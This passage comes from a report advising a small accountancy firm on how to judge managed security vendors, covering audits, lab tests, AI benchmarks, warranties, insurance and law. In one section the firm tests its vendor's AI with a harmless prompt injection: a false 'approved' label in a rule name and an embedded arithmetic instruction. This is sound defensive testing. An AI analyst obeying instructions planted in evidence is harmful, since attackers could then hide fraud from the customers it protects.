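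The hardest objection to answer is that reporting uncertainty could lose a vendor sales. Buyers who can't judge quality will probably prefer a rival's green tick to a vendor's admission that it missed six mailboxes. Few vendors are likely to disclose that their software misses one attack in 20 unless customers or regulators require all vendors to publish such figures.

Vendors are more likely to be candid about coverage, because they can fix most gaps cheaply after reporting them and then advertise full coverage. Buyers can also test whether a vendor reports gaps. The example firm could have its IT provider remove the vendor's access to one unimportant mailbox for a week, then check whether the next report mentions the missing mailbox.

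## How buyers can check a vendor's claims

A buyer can remove the vendor's access to one mailbox to see whether the vendor admits to gaps, but this doesn't show whether the vendor notices attacks. Most certificates don't show that either, because they mainly cover how the vendor runs its own company. The buyer can get the most direct evidence by imitating an attack on its own accounts, which even a 40-person firm can do on a small scale.

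| Check | What it can show | Cost to the firm | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | How carefully the vendor runs its own systems | An hour or two | Little to check the auditor and scope, a lot to judge the contents |
| Penetration-test summary | Whether hired attackers got into the vendor's systems | An hour | Some |
| Laboratory test | Whether the product caught imitated attacks in a laboratory | An hour or two | Some |
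| AI benchmark | How well a bare language model investigates | An hour or two | A lot |
| Test in the firm's own systems | Whether the service noticed this attack at this firm | From an hour to several thousand pounds | An IT provider or hired tester |
| Someone else's judgment | Depends on what they can see and who pays them | From nothing to a consultant's fee | Little |

### Documents about the vendor

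A SOC 2 report covers the controls that protect the vendor's systems and its customers' data, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A Type II report is much better evidence, because a Type I report can include a control that the vendor introduced only the day before the report's date.

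An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an outside body found the vendor has a working system for listing its security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certificate is only about a page long, but a separate document, the statement of applicability, lists the standard controls the vendor uses and its reasons for leaving out others.

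A penetration-test summary describes what hired testers found when they attacked the vendor's systems, usually over a week or two. The most important detail is which systems they attacked, because a test of the vendor's public website doesn't cover the system that holds customers' tokens. A good summary also includes the test date and whether the testers returned to check the repairs.

None of these documents measures how well the vendor detects attacks. An auditor could correctly confirm that analysts opened every alert within 30 minutes, even if those analysts then dismissed half of the real attacks as false alarms. The documents are mainly evidence about the risk that the vendor itself will be compromised, which is still useful because a careless vendor can expose the buyer however good its product is.

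An office manager can check the scope of a vendor's audit report without understanding the controls. The report should name the company and service in the firm's contract, and the period it covers should have ended within the past year. A "qualified" opinion means the auditor found a significant problem. The report may exclude suppliers, such as the company that provides the vendor's language model, and it usually lists what customers have to do themselves.

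The next step is to verify the auditor. The dispute over Delve showed that this can matter more than checking the document's text. In the US, state boards of accountancy license the firms that sign SOC 2 reports, and anyone can look up a license online. For ISO 27001, the certifying body should be accredited by a national body such as Britain's UKAS. The buyer can then call the auditor, using a phone number from the official register, and ask whether it issued the document.

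IANS also recommends asking whether the auditor has business ties to the company whose compliance software the vendor uses, and how many clients it audits a year. If five accountants issue 400 reports a year, each report gets less than three days of one person's time, which would be very little for reviewing several months of evidence.

IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own security claims at random and check that current evidence exists for each. A buyer can ask a vendor for evidence in the same way. If a fifth of the vendor's claims lack evidence, a buyer who checks ten at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. An office manager may not be able to judge a report on a practice recovery from backups, but can see whether the vendor has one and when it was written.

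### Laboratory tests

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods. Vendors volunteer their products for its ATT&CK Evaluations. As Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's staff study a known group of attackers, rebuild its tools and break into a mock company's network while the products monitor it. MITRE publishes what each product detected but doesn't rank them.

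Most of MITRE's rounds test software, but the example firm buys a service, so the managed-services rounds are more relevant. In the latest of these, from 2024, MITRE tested 11 providers against imitations of attacks by a ransomware gang and a Chinese hacking group called menuPass. But the providers knew they were being tested and could assign their best analysts. Many have also handed much of the work to AI since then.

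The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives runs attacks against business products and certifies those that do well enough. SE Labs, in London, follows each attack from the first phishing email to the theft or encryption of data. For its *Advanced Security Test Report* (2026), for example, SE Labs attacked a Palo Alto Networks product the way ransomware gangs do. Following the whole attack shows whether a product stops it early or raises an alert while the attacker carries on.

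The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members are mostly testers and vendors, publishes a standard for running such tests. A tester that follows it announces the test, publishes a plan, discloses who is funding the test and lets vendors comment on the results. AMTSO checks whether the tester followed this procedure but doesn't check whether the attacks were realistic. The testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors in 2018, alleging that they were using the standard to boycott testers who didn't follow it, and dropped the case the next year. Because vendors helped write the standard, it probably does more to protect them from unfair tests than to protect buyers from tests that are too easy.

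Vendors provide most of the money for laboratory tests, through entry fees, payments for detailed feedback or licenses to advertise the results. This doesn't make the results false, because a laboratory that passed everyone would be no use to the better vendors. Some products do fail, and AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 passed in September. Vendors' use of the results is the larger problem.

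### How vendors choose their results

Suppose a product catches 90% of attacks and a laboratory runs 20 attacks against it. The product has a 12% chance of a perfect score. If the vendor enters the product in five such tests and advertises only the best result, the chance that it can advertise a perfect score rises to 48%.

Buyers also have trouble finding out which products failed certification. In 2025, AV-Comparatives listed ten certified products but did not name the two vendors that failed. A buyer who doesn't find a product on that list can't tell whether it failed or was never entered.

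A perfect score can also cover less than it seems to. CrowdStrike advertises 100% detection and 100% protection with no false positives in MITRE's 2025 round. This is a good result, but MITRE imitated only two attackers in that round, a criminal group and a Chinese-aligned espionage group. Each attack has many steps, so a product can record dozens of detections from two intrusions.

A buyer also can't compare a vendor's scores from year to year. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said that each annual test differs greatly from the last, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). The same article reports that Microsoft was promoting its ranking in the test as late as December 2024. MITRE doesn't rank products, so any ranking is someone else's interpretation of the data.

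### Why large vendors left MITRE's test

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to focus on developing their products. The number of vendors in the main test had already fallen from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024, and fell to 11 in 2025, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*.

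Clancy accepted that taking part uses a lot of staff time. He also admitted that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard and had let its yearly vendor forum lapse. A product manager at the software company ManageEngine pointed to two changes that made the test riskier for vendors. In 2024 MITRE began counting alerts, so a product could no longer do well by flagging everything, and in 2025 it added attacks on cloud systems. Both changes made the test more useful to the example firm, whose records are all in the cloud.

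Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, was blunter, calling the tests "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily for publicity. CrowdStrike competes with all three vendors that left and had itself missed the 2024 round, but Patrick Garrity, a vulnerability researcher at VulnCheck, made roughly the same criticism.

These explanations are compatible. A vendor that expects to do well has reason to enter an expensive test for the publicity, but less reason once the test gets harder. A missing result therefore doesn't mean that a vendor failed, but the vendors that remain aren't a fair sample either. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* defended outside testing, arguing that security products can be a "black box". Forrester, an analyst firm, sells research to vendors and buyers.

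MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 and has been preparing another round of its test. The managed detection company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part. SE Labs has launched a rival program called PIVOT, whose entrants include CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet, Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks. Palo Alto Networks had left MITRE's test a year earlier, but its entry in PIVOT suggests that it doesn't object to all outside testing.

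PIVOT's testers began in July and planned to finish in October, with results due in January 2027. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* explains that the lab keeps the attack groups it imitates secret until testing ends, which makes it harder for vendors to prepare for particular attacks. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication. Their review is a real check, though both firms have vendors as clients. SE Labs ran the pilot in private, so buyers can't compare its results with the public ones.

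PIVOT is for large companies with security teams. A good result in January would show that a product can catch certain attacks when specialists set it up. The example firm would still need to ask whether its own contract includes the same product, features and settings.

### Benchmarks for AI analysts

Vendors that use language models may also cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. Benchmarks differ widely in how much of an analyst's job they test.

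*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about malicious programs and threat reports. The models answered 23 to 34% of the malware questions and 43 to 53% of the threat-report questions correctly. A model had to select every correct option and no others, and random guessing would score under 2%, so these scores are better than they look. The tests preceded Claude 4 and GPT-5, so the results cover only older models.

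The benchmark came from Meta and CrowdStrike, which sells AI security agents. Every malware question concerned a program already known to be malicious, so these questions didn't test whether a model can tell that something is wrong, which is the main thing the example firm pays for. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for not requiring models to find evidence in raw data. Deason and colleagues warn that their own benchmark's scores don't predict performance in a real organization.

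*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks closer to real work. It simulated eight attacks on a fictional ski company and had models search 57 tables of logs to answer 589 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 0.606 out of 1. Wrong answers could earn partial credit for containing clues found along the way, so this score doesn't mean the model answered 61% of the questions correctly.

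In the attack most like the São Paulo login, a criminal took over an email account to commit payment fraud. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on it, but each question gave the model a known alert and some of the accounts or computers involved to start from. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft. When Microsoft (2025) promoted the benchmark, it also promised versions built around the threats in each customer's own systems. The example firm would learn more from these than from a ski company's logs, although Microsoft would be designing the tests for its own products.

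Models do much worse without a starting point. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 log records at a time and asked them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. This probably makes the models look worse than they are, because an analyst can often stop an attack after spotting just one event.

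The security company Simbian promotes this benchmark with a very different number. According to TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense*, Claude Opus 4.6 found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker goal. Averaging by goal gives rare kinds of events as much weight as common ones, which may explain some of the difference. Simbian also claims its own product is 95% accurate. That figure means little by itself, because a tool that closed all of the example firm's alerts would be 99.8% accurate.

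*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 370 cases with varying amounts of log data. Where the logs held enough evidence of an attacker's action, the models retrieved that evidence 44.3% of the time on average. Their reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0% of the actions. A customer who reads only the report would therefore miss much of the evidence the AI had retrieved.

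All of these scores go out of date quickly. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages of an investigation set by SentinelLabs, while the slightly older GPT-5.5 stalled early, according to MalwareTips' *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models*. Faulty marking can also make scores wrong. CyberSOCEval's creators had to correct their results after Microsoft found a bug in the benchmark's malware test. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) warns of similar errors wherever simple software extracts a verdict from a model's written answer.

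A benchmark score can at best help a buyer choose between models. The vendor's product adds search tools, detection rules and analysts to the model, and may perform much better or worse than the model alone. Buyers can learn more by asking how the vendor tested the finished product.

### Tests in the firm's own systems

Products that do well in laboratories can do badly in use. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) is based on more than 338 million simulated attacks. Picus sells these simulations, so poor results help its sales. A defense that fails to block an action may also still detect it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has less to gain from poor results. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that CISA's testers took control of the central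 account systems of two critical infrastructure organizations, and that only one security operations center detected and contained the initial break-in.

The cheapest live test uses a harmless file called EICAR, a line of 68 characters that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as malicious. The IT provider saves it on one laptop and waits for the vendor to react. If nothing happens, the protection may be off or disconnected. A pass doesn't show that the product would catch real malware, because every vendor knows this file in advance.

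A decoy credential is a password or key that no honest person has a reason to use. The IT provider could create an account with no access to anything, leave its password in a file called "old logins", and set the cloud service to email the office manager whenever someone tries it. This alert doesn't depend on the vendor. If the email arrives and the vendor doesn't call, the vendor has probably missed something. The IT provider should trigger the decoy once on purpose to confirm that the email arrives and the vendor calls.

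A simulated attack tests more of the service. The IT provider could imitate the São Paulo login by signing in to the office manager's account through a foreign VPN and adding a rule that forwards messages containing "invoice" to an outside address the firm controls. The office manager then times how long the vendor takes to call. The test takes about an hour, and the provider removes the rule afterwards.

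The same attack can include a harmless prompt injection. The provider repeats the attack with a forwarding rule whose name labels it as approved by the security manager, since false claims of authority worked well in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. If the vendor catches the plain version but misses this one, the rule's name may have misled its AI, and both versions are worth repeating to rule out chance.

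Another version asks the AI to add 19 and 23 and put the answer in its report. If "42" appears there, the AI followed an instruction in the evidence rather than just quoting the text, which doesn't contain that number. If "42" doesn't appear, the firm has learned only that this wording failed.

Before simulating an attack, the firm needs written permission from the vendor and should check the cloud company's rules, because unauthorized access is a crime in Britain and many other countries. One manager at the vendor should know the date, but the analysts on duty shouldn't, because they may respond differently to a test they expect than to a real attack.

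### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a vendor catches all 20 attacks in a series of independent tests. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest miss rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A vendor with a perfect score in 20 tests could still be missing up to 14% of attacks. With more than about 20 tests, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same upper limit.

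| Number of tests | Highest plausible miss rate with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

The example firm can't afford 300 tests, and even 60 would be a lot. A hired tester who charges roughly £1,000 a day and runs ten simulated attacks daily would charge about £6,000 for 60.

A few tests can still expose a very bad vendor. In the earlier example, a good vendor found every breach and a poor one found only a third. The poor vendor would have a (1/3)³, or about 4%, chance of passing three independent tests. If the office manager starts out thinking the vendor is equally likely to be good or poor, three passes raise the probability that it is good to about 96%, which quiet years could never do. But a mediocre vendor that catches 80% of attacks would pass all three tests about half the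 time, so three passes are weak evidence that a vendor is better than mediocre.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent. Saving the EICAR file on 60 laptops repeats one test, whether the product recognizes EICAR, 60 times. It may reveal laptops where the software is off, but it doesn't show that the product misses fewer than 5% of real attacks.

The tests must also resemble the attacks the firm faces. Suppose half of those attacks use malicious files and half use stolen passwords, and the product catches every attack that uses a malicious file but only 40% of those that use stolen passwords. If the firm ran twenty tests, all with malicious files, the product would catch every one. That result would suggest a miss rate of at most 14%, but the product would miss 30% of the firm's real attacks.

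For an accountancy practice, the tests should mostly involve phishing, stolen passwords, forwarding rules and fake payment requests. AI hasn't made this list obsolete. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research in which AI made attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the usual methods. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) notes that the hackers who breached the medical device maker Stryker in March didn't need a sophisticated, previously unknown flaw. But tests should probably put more weight on how quickly the vendor responds, since one that takes six hours to call may be too late.

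Some tests should use harmless events, because a vendor that treats everything as an attack would catch every simulated attack. For example, a partner could sign in through a well-known VPN on an ordinary afternoon. If the vendor locks the account without asking anyone, it might do the same on January 31. The firm should also repeat its tests at least once a year, because the vendor may have changed its model.

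### Asking someone else to check

An insurer loses money when a customer has an expensive breach, and it sees claims from thousands of firms. It can therefore compare products by real losses, which no laboratory can do. But firms that choose different products also differ in other ways, so the product may not explain the difference in losses, and an intruder who quietly reads email may never cause a claim. Coalition and At-Bay, two American insurers, also sell managed detection and response, so they have a financial interest in recommending it.

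A trade body for accountants knows what work its members do and what would seriously disrupt it in January, when they are busy. But it may also take sponsorship or commission from the vendors it recommends, so buyers should ask about this before relying on a "preferred partner" logo.

Pooled purchasing is more promising. If 200 practices buy together and share one specialist who costs £60,000 a year, each pays £300 a year. The specialist can read the SOC 2 report properly, and the group is large enough to demand staffing figures and the right to run unannounced tests. This gives small firms some of the expertise and influence that Nather said they lack. The conflict of interest usually comes from how the group is funded. Many buying groups are funded by a percentage of what members spend, so they earn more from expensive products. A group that puts all its members with one vendor also creates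 the shared risk described earlier.

The practices can also pool their test results. If 60 of them each run one simulated attack, using different methods on different days, the group gets 60 tests for about an hour of work per firm. Detecting all 60 would put the vendor's miss rate below about 5%, and each firm would also learn whether its own accounts were connected. The practices would need to stagger the tests over several months, because a vendor that recognized the pattern could start watching for the tests.

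Public agencies such as CISA and Britain's NCSC don't sell security products. Much of their advice is free, and CISA also scans organizations' internet-facing systems for free. But agencies rarely say which commercial product is better, and their testers can visit only a few organizations. They also have other interests. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that sometimes keeps software flaws secret for its own use, though this is unlikely to distort advice to an accountancy practice about passwords.

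An independent adviser can look at the example firm's actual settings, which none of the others will do. The firm should pay by the hour and ask for a written statement that the adviser receives nothing from any vendor. Even then, the adviser has a conflict of interest, because finding problems may lead to more work fixing them. The firm's IT provider has a stronger conflict if it resells the product, because a failed test would reflect badly on its choice. It can still run the simple tests, as long as the office manager chooses the date and receives the vendor's call directly.

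### A short list for the example firm

The office manager can ask the first five questions before signing and run the four tests in the first few months. The second and third questions are based on VikingCloud's list for buyers, which also includes a question about how the vendor would reverse a mistaken shutdown.

| Question or test | A good result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed your SOC 2 Type II report, and does it cover this service? | A licensed firm that confirms it signed | Someone outside checked the vendor's own security, but not its detection |
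| Which alerts does your AI close without a person reading them, and how do you check its work? | A share, plus regular tests with known attacks | The vendor tries to measure what it misses |
| If you lock out a partner by mistake, how fast can you undo it? | A time limit in the contract and a number that someone answers at night | A mistake on January 31 would cost minutes or hours, not the whole evening |
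| Which laboratory last tested this product, and where is the full report? | A link to the laboratory's own page, misses included | The product caught those attacks with the laboratory's settings |
| May we test you without warning the analysts? | Yes, in writing | The firm can check the service; a refusal leaves it relying on the vendor's word |
| Save the EICAR file on one laptop | An alert within minutes | The software on that laptop is on and reporting |
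| Sign in through a foreign VPN and add a forwarding rule | A call within the time the contract promises | The service notices a common kind of email fraud at this firm |
| Repeat this with a false approval in the rule's name | The same call | This particular wording didn't mislead the AI |
| Have a partner use an ordinary VPN | No lockout, or a quick question first | The vendor doesn't pass the other tests by flagging everything |

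The forwarding-rule test is the best use of a single free afternoon. A vendor that catches 95% of attacks has a 14% chance of missing at least one in three independent tests, so after one miss the office manager should ask for an explanation and test again rather than leave. The chance that such a vendor would miss two or more of the three is less than 1%, so after a second miss the firm should start looking for another vendor.

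## Who pays when the protection fails

A firm can test its vendor carefully and still suffer a breach. Suppose ransomware gets past the vendor in late January and costs the example firm £200,000, mostly in work it can't do. Losses this large are rare. The median business in DSIT's survey put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and only about one in 20 put it above £4,000, though DSIT warns that its figures don't fully reflect the most expensive incidents. A firm that suffers such a loss will probably recover very little of it from its vendor.

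### What the contract leaves with the customer

Vendors usually cap the total they can owe a customer, often at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the example firm pays £6,000 a year, such a cap would limit its claim to 3% of the loss, even if it could prove the vendor was at fault. Vendors also commonly exclude lost profits and decline to promise that they will catch every attack. Declining to make that promise is reasonable, since no product catches everything.

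The service terms can make fault hard to prove. Under Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, Sophos decides how serious an event is, and that classification determines what it owes the customer. It aims to start acting within 30 minutes of opening a case but does not commit to doing so. It may filter out activity it reasonably judges harmless, with no obligation to review it again. It also chooses the form, content and frequency of its reports.

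If an agent working under these terms closed the São Paulo alert by mistake, the example firm would have to show that the judgment was unreasonable given what Sophos knew at the time, and Sophos would hold most of the evidence. The terms also don't entitle the firm to a report listing the mailboxes nobody checked.

The customer must also set up its systems so that the right data reaches Sophos, and choose how much Sophos can do without asking. Sophos accepts no liability for damage that results if the office manager refuses its request to make a change. If the manager authorizes changes in advance, the customer acknowledges that they could interrupt its systems.

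A firm that buys through its IT provider may have even less protection. ArmorPoint's *Unmanaged EDR Solution Agreement* (2025), for endpoint protection that customers run themselves, rejects all liability for services from a reseller or managed service provider. ArmorPoint also isn't bound by anything the reseller agreed with the customer. Under 2021 terms from the British reseller Chess ICT, Sophos was not liable for service failures caused by a customer failing to meet its obligations, including every requirement identified in Sophos' health checks.

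English law gives the firm some help. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that uses its own standard terms to limit its liability to another business generally has to show that the limit is reasonable. In 1996, the Court of Appeal refused to let ICL, a computer company with £50 million of insurance, rely on a £100,000 cap after its faulty software led St Albans council to set a local tax too low. But the example firm would need to go to court to challenge its vendor's limit this way, and it may not be able to if American law governs the contract.

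### Breach warranties

Some vendors offer a breach warranty, a promise to pay part of the customer's costs if an attack succeeds. Advertised limits can reach $1 million. Woods and Moore (2020) asked in *Cyber Warranties* whether these offers fix a problem in the market or are a marketing trick. A warranty could in principle help customers who can't judge a product's quality, because a vendor with a poor product would have to pay out more often, but this depends on the warranty's terms.

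Sophos's warranty for its MDR Complete service pays up to $1 million a year, but no more than $1,000 for each license or each breached computer, whichever gives the lower total. The example firm, with 40 computers, could therefore claim at most $40,000, or about £30,000. The warranty also covers only certain costs, including legal fees, notices to the people affected, regulatory fines and ransoms.

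| Part of the £200,000 loss | Amount | Warranty, if the firm meets every condition | Typical cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees lost while the firm can't work | £90,000 | Nothing | Covered after a waiting period |
| Investigating the attack and rebuilding computers | £50,000 | Nothing | Covered |
| Legal advice and letters to clients | £25,000 | £25,000 | Covered |
| Compensation to clients | £35,000 | Nothing | Covered here or by professional indemnity insurance |

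The firm would get £25,000 at best, and it would probably get nothing. The warranty covers only ransomware that causes an irretrievable loss of data. Sophos requires customers to back up their data routinely, but it doesn't pay if they can restore most of it from a backup. The warranty therefore mainly covers firms that kept good backups and lost those in the attack too. A payment fraud that began with the São Paulo login wouldn't qualify, because it involves no ransomware.

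Other conditions would be hard for a firm without security staff to meet. If an attack exploits a flaw that a critical update fixes, the firm can claim only if it installed the update, including any restart, within seven days. It must report a suspected breach within 24 hours and state its intention to claim within five days. It must also let Sophos act without approval, at least when nobody at the firm answers, so a firm whose office manager insists on approving every action gives up the warranty.

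The customer's environment must have a health score of 100 just before the attack. If each of the 40 computers has a 98% chance of being set up correctly on a given day, and one mistake anywhere lowers the score, the chance of a perfect score is:

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

Sophos also excludes attacks that result from employees' negligence, or from malware that an employee introduced "intentionally or unintentionally". It gives malware testing as an example, but read literally, the exclusion could cover a partner who opens an infected attachment. The warranty does not cover failures of Sophos' own infrastructure or software failures that affect customers on a large scale, so it would be unlikely to help after a vendor compromise or an outage like CrowdStrike's.

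Accepting a warranty can even leave the customer worse off. Under Sophos's warranty, the payment is the customer's only remedy for the breach, as far as the law allows, and disputes go to arbitration in London, which could easily cost more than £25,000. This warranty excludes customers of managed service providers. Sophos has a separate one for them, under which the provider remains responsible for good security practice.

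Whether a warranty is evidence of a vendor's quality depends on its conditions. In the earlier example, the firm had a 5% yearly chance of a breach with a good vendor and 15% with a poor one. A warranty that paid £30,000 after every breach would cost the good vendor £1,500 per customer each year and the poor one £4,500. The poor vendor could hardly afford that out of a £6,000 fee, so the offer would be good evidence of quality. If only one breach in 50 met the conditions, the costs would fall to £30 and £90. Both vendors could then afford to offer the warranty, so a buyer would learn almost nothing about their quality from it.

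An insurer may also pay the claims. Rapid7, another managed detection vendor, limits its warranty to its Managed Threat Complete Ultimate service or a similar one that its underwriter approves. Insurance makes a warranty a somewhat weaker signal, because a year with many claims costs the vendor less. But an insurer that expected many claims would charge more or refuse to cover the warranty.

Vendors rarely publish figures showing how often they compensate customers when protection fails. A vendor that advertises zero claims might have an excellent product or payout conditions that no customer can meet. A buyer should ask how many customers filed claims, how many the vendor paid, and why it rejected the others.

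### What insurance adds

Cyber insurance covers far more of the £200,000 than the contract or the warranty does, as the table shows. It also typically gives the firm a phone number for investigators and lawyers. On the first morning, an office manager may need this help as much as the money. DSIT found that 55% of small businesses had some insurance against cyber risks. Policies often have a much lower limit for payment fraud, so an accountancy practice should check that limit first.

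A firm can lose its insurance because of a wrong answer on the application form. Insurers ask about security measures such as login checks, backups and whether anyone monitors the firm's computers, and the office manager has to rely on the vendor or IT provider for the answers. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a manufacturer's policy. Travelers said the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to the cancellation.

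British law is more lenient about honest mistakes. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if an insurer would have charged a higher premium had it known the truth, it can reduce the payment in proportion. If the firm paid £1,500 for a policy that should have cost £2,000, it would receive three quarters of its claim, or £150,000 of the £200,000 before any deductible. False reassurance could therefore leave the firm exposed to an attack and then reduce its insurance payment. The IT provider should put its answers to the insurer's questions in writing.

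Some insurers give discounts to customers of particular vendors. A discount may reflect lower losses among those customers, but it may also reflect a commercial arrangement. A firm should check whether changing vendors, or disconnecting one after it is breached, would affect its cover.

Claims can turn into disputes that last longer than a 40-person practice could wait for £200,000. Southwest Airlines had a computer failure in 2016, and the law firm Crowell & Moring reports that a court sided with the airline against one of its insurers in January 2026.

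An insurer that pays a claim can try to recover the money from the vendor. Blackbaud, which sells software to charities and schools, suffered a ransomware attack in 2020. According to *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in February that insurers could seek to recover their policyholders' losses collectively from Blackbaud. A charity that lost £10,000 would rarely sue a large software company, but an insurer that had covered hundreds of such losses might. This may be the most realistic way to make vendors bear small customers' losses.

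### Two large lawsuits

Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 and put its losses at $550 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the judge relied on Delta's argument that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer.

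The ruling was only a partial win for Delta. The judge threw out claims including product liability and deceptive business practices, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike blames the length of the disruption on Delta's outdated systems and refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The judge decided only which claims could continue, not who was right.

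The size of any award may depend on the contract. 2LT reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Georgia law to limit damages to a few million dollars even if Delta wins. An award of $5 million would cover less than 1% of Delta's loss, compared with 3% for the example firm. Courts are often less willing to enforce a cap when a vendor has been grossly negligent, which is partly why the gross negligence claim matters so much.

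People who have no contract with the vendor have done worse in court. Air passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their case. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May without giving reasons.

The bleach maker Clorox is suing Cognizant, which ran its IT service desk, for $380 million over a 2023 cyberattack. Clorox alleges that a hacker phoned the desk and got employees' passwords just by asking (Insurance Journal, *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, 2025). Cognizant denies wrongdoing and argues that Clorox hired it only for help-desk work and had inadequate security of its own (*Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380M Cyberattack Access Breach*). In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but kept most of the case (Atkins, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit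 Over Login Sharing*, 2026).

Clorox has unusually clear evidence, because its complaint quotes transcripts of the calls. A customer whose vendor's AI wrongly closed an alert would need the vendor's records to show what data the agent examined and why it closed the alert. The example firm should therefore ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to keep those records for at least a year and hand them over after a breach.

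### False advertising

Regulators can act against a vendor's claims even if no customer can afford to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has brought two cases about AI detection products, although neither company sold cyber defense.

Evolv Technologies sold AI scanners meant to detect weapons at the entrances of schools and other buildings. In 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects, and that one scanner had missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing. Evolv settled and agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. Workado advertised its software as 98% accurate at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the software was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests, because its developers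 had trained it mainly on academic writing.

Workado's case is the closer match for a security vendor that advertises 99% accuracy, because Workado's figure might have been defensible for one kind of text but not for the text its customers used the product on. But neither company paid a fine, and an order to stop making a claim doesn't compensate a customer who has already suffered a breach.

### What vendors must disclose

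Most of the new laws on security vendors set rules for protecting systems and reporting incidents. They don't make vendors pay customers' losses.

| Law | Which vendors it covers | What customers should hear | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 directive | Medium and large managed security providers | Significant incidents likely to harm the service, where appropriate | In application since October 2024, through national laws |
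| EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Exploited flaws and severe incidents, with steps users can take | Reporting since September 11, 2026; main duties from December 11, 2027 |
| EU certification of managed security services | Providers that choose to apply | Whether the provider has a certificate | Legal basis since 2025; the EU's cyber security agency is to draft the scheme |
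| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Medium and large managed service providers | That an incident has probably affected them, and why | Still in Parliament |

The UK Bill would matter most to the example firm. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) confirms that the Bill covers outside security operations centers and other security services that connect to a customer's systems. The Bill doesn't cover companies that only sell software as a product, or most small providers. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* defines small providers as those with fewer than 50 employees and turnover of up to €10 million. Regulators could still designate a small provider as a critical supplier, but they are unlikely to do so for one that looks after accountants and dentists. The Bill would probably cover the example firm's vendor but not its local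 IT provider, which may hold the only administrator account.

A covered provider would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and send a full report within 72 hours. Its duty to identify and tell the customers probably affected would begin only after that report, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025). A customer could therefore wait more than three days without the provider breaking the rule, while Klue's attacker needed about one day. A good provider would warn customers sooner, and the firm can ask for a 24-hour limit in its contract.

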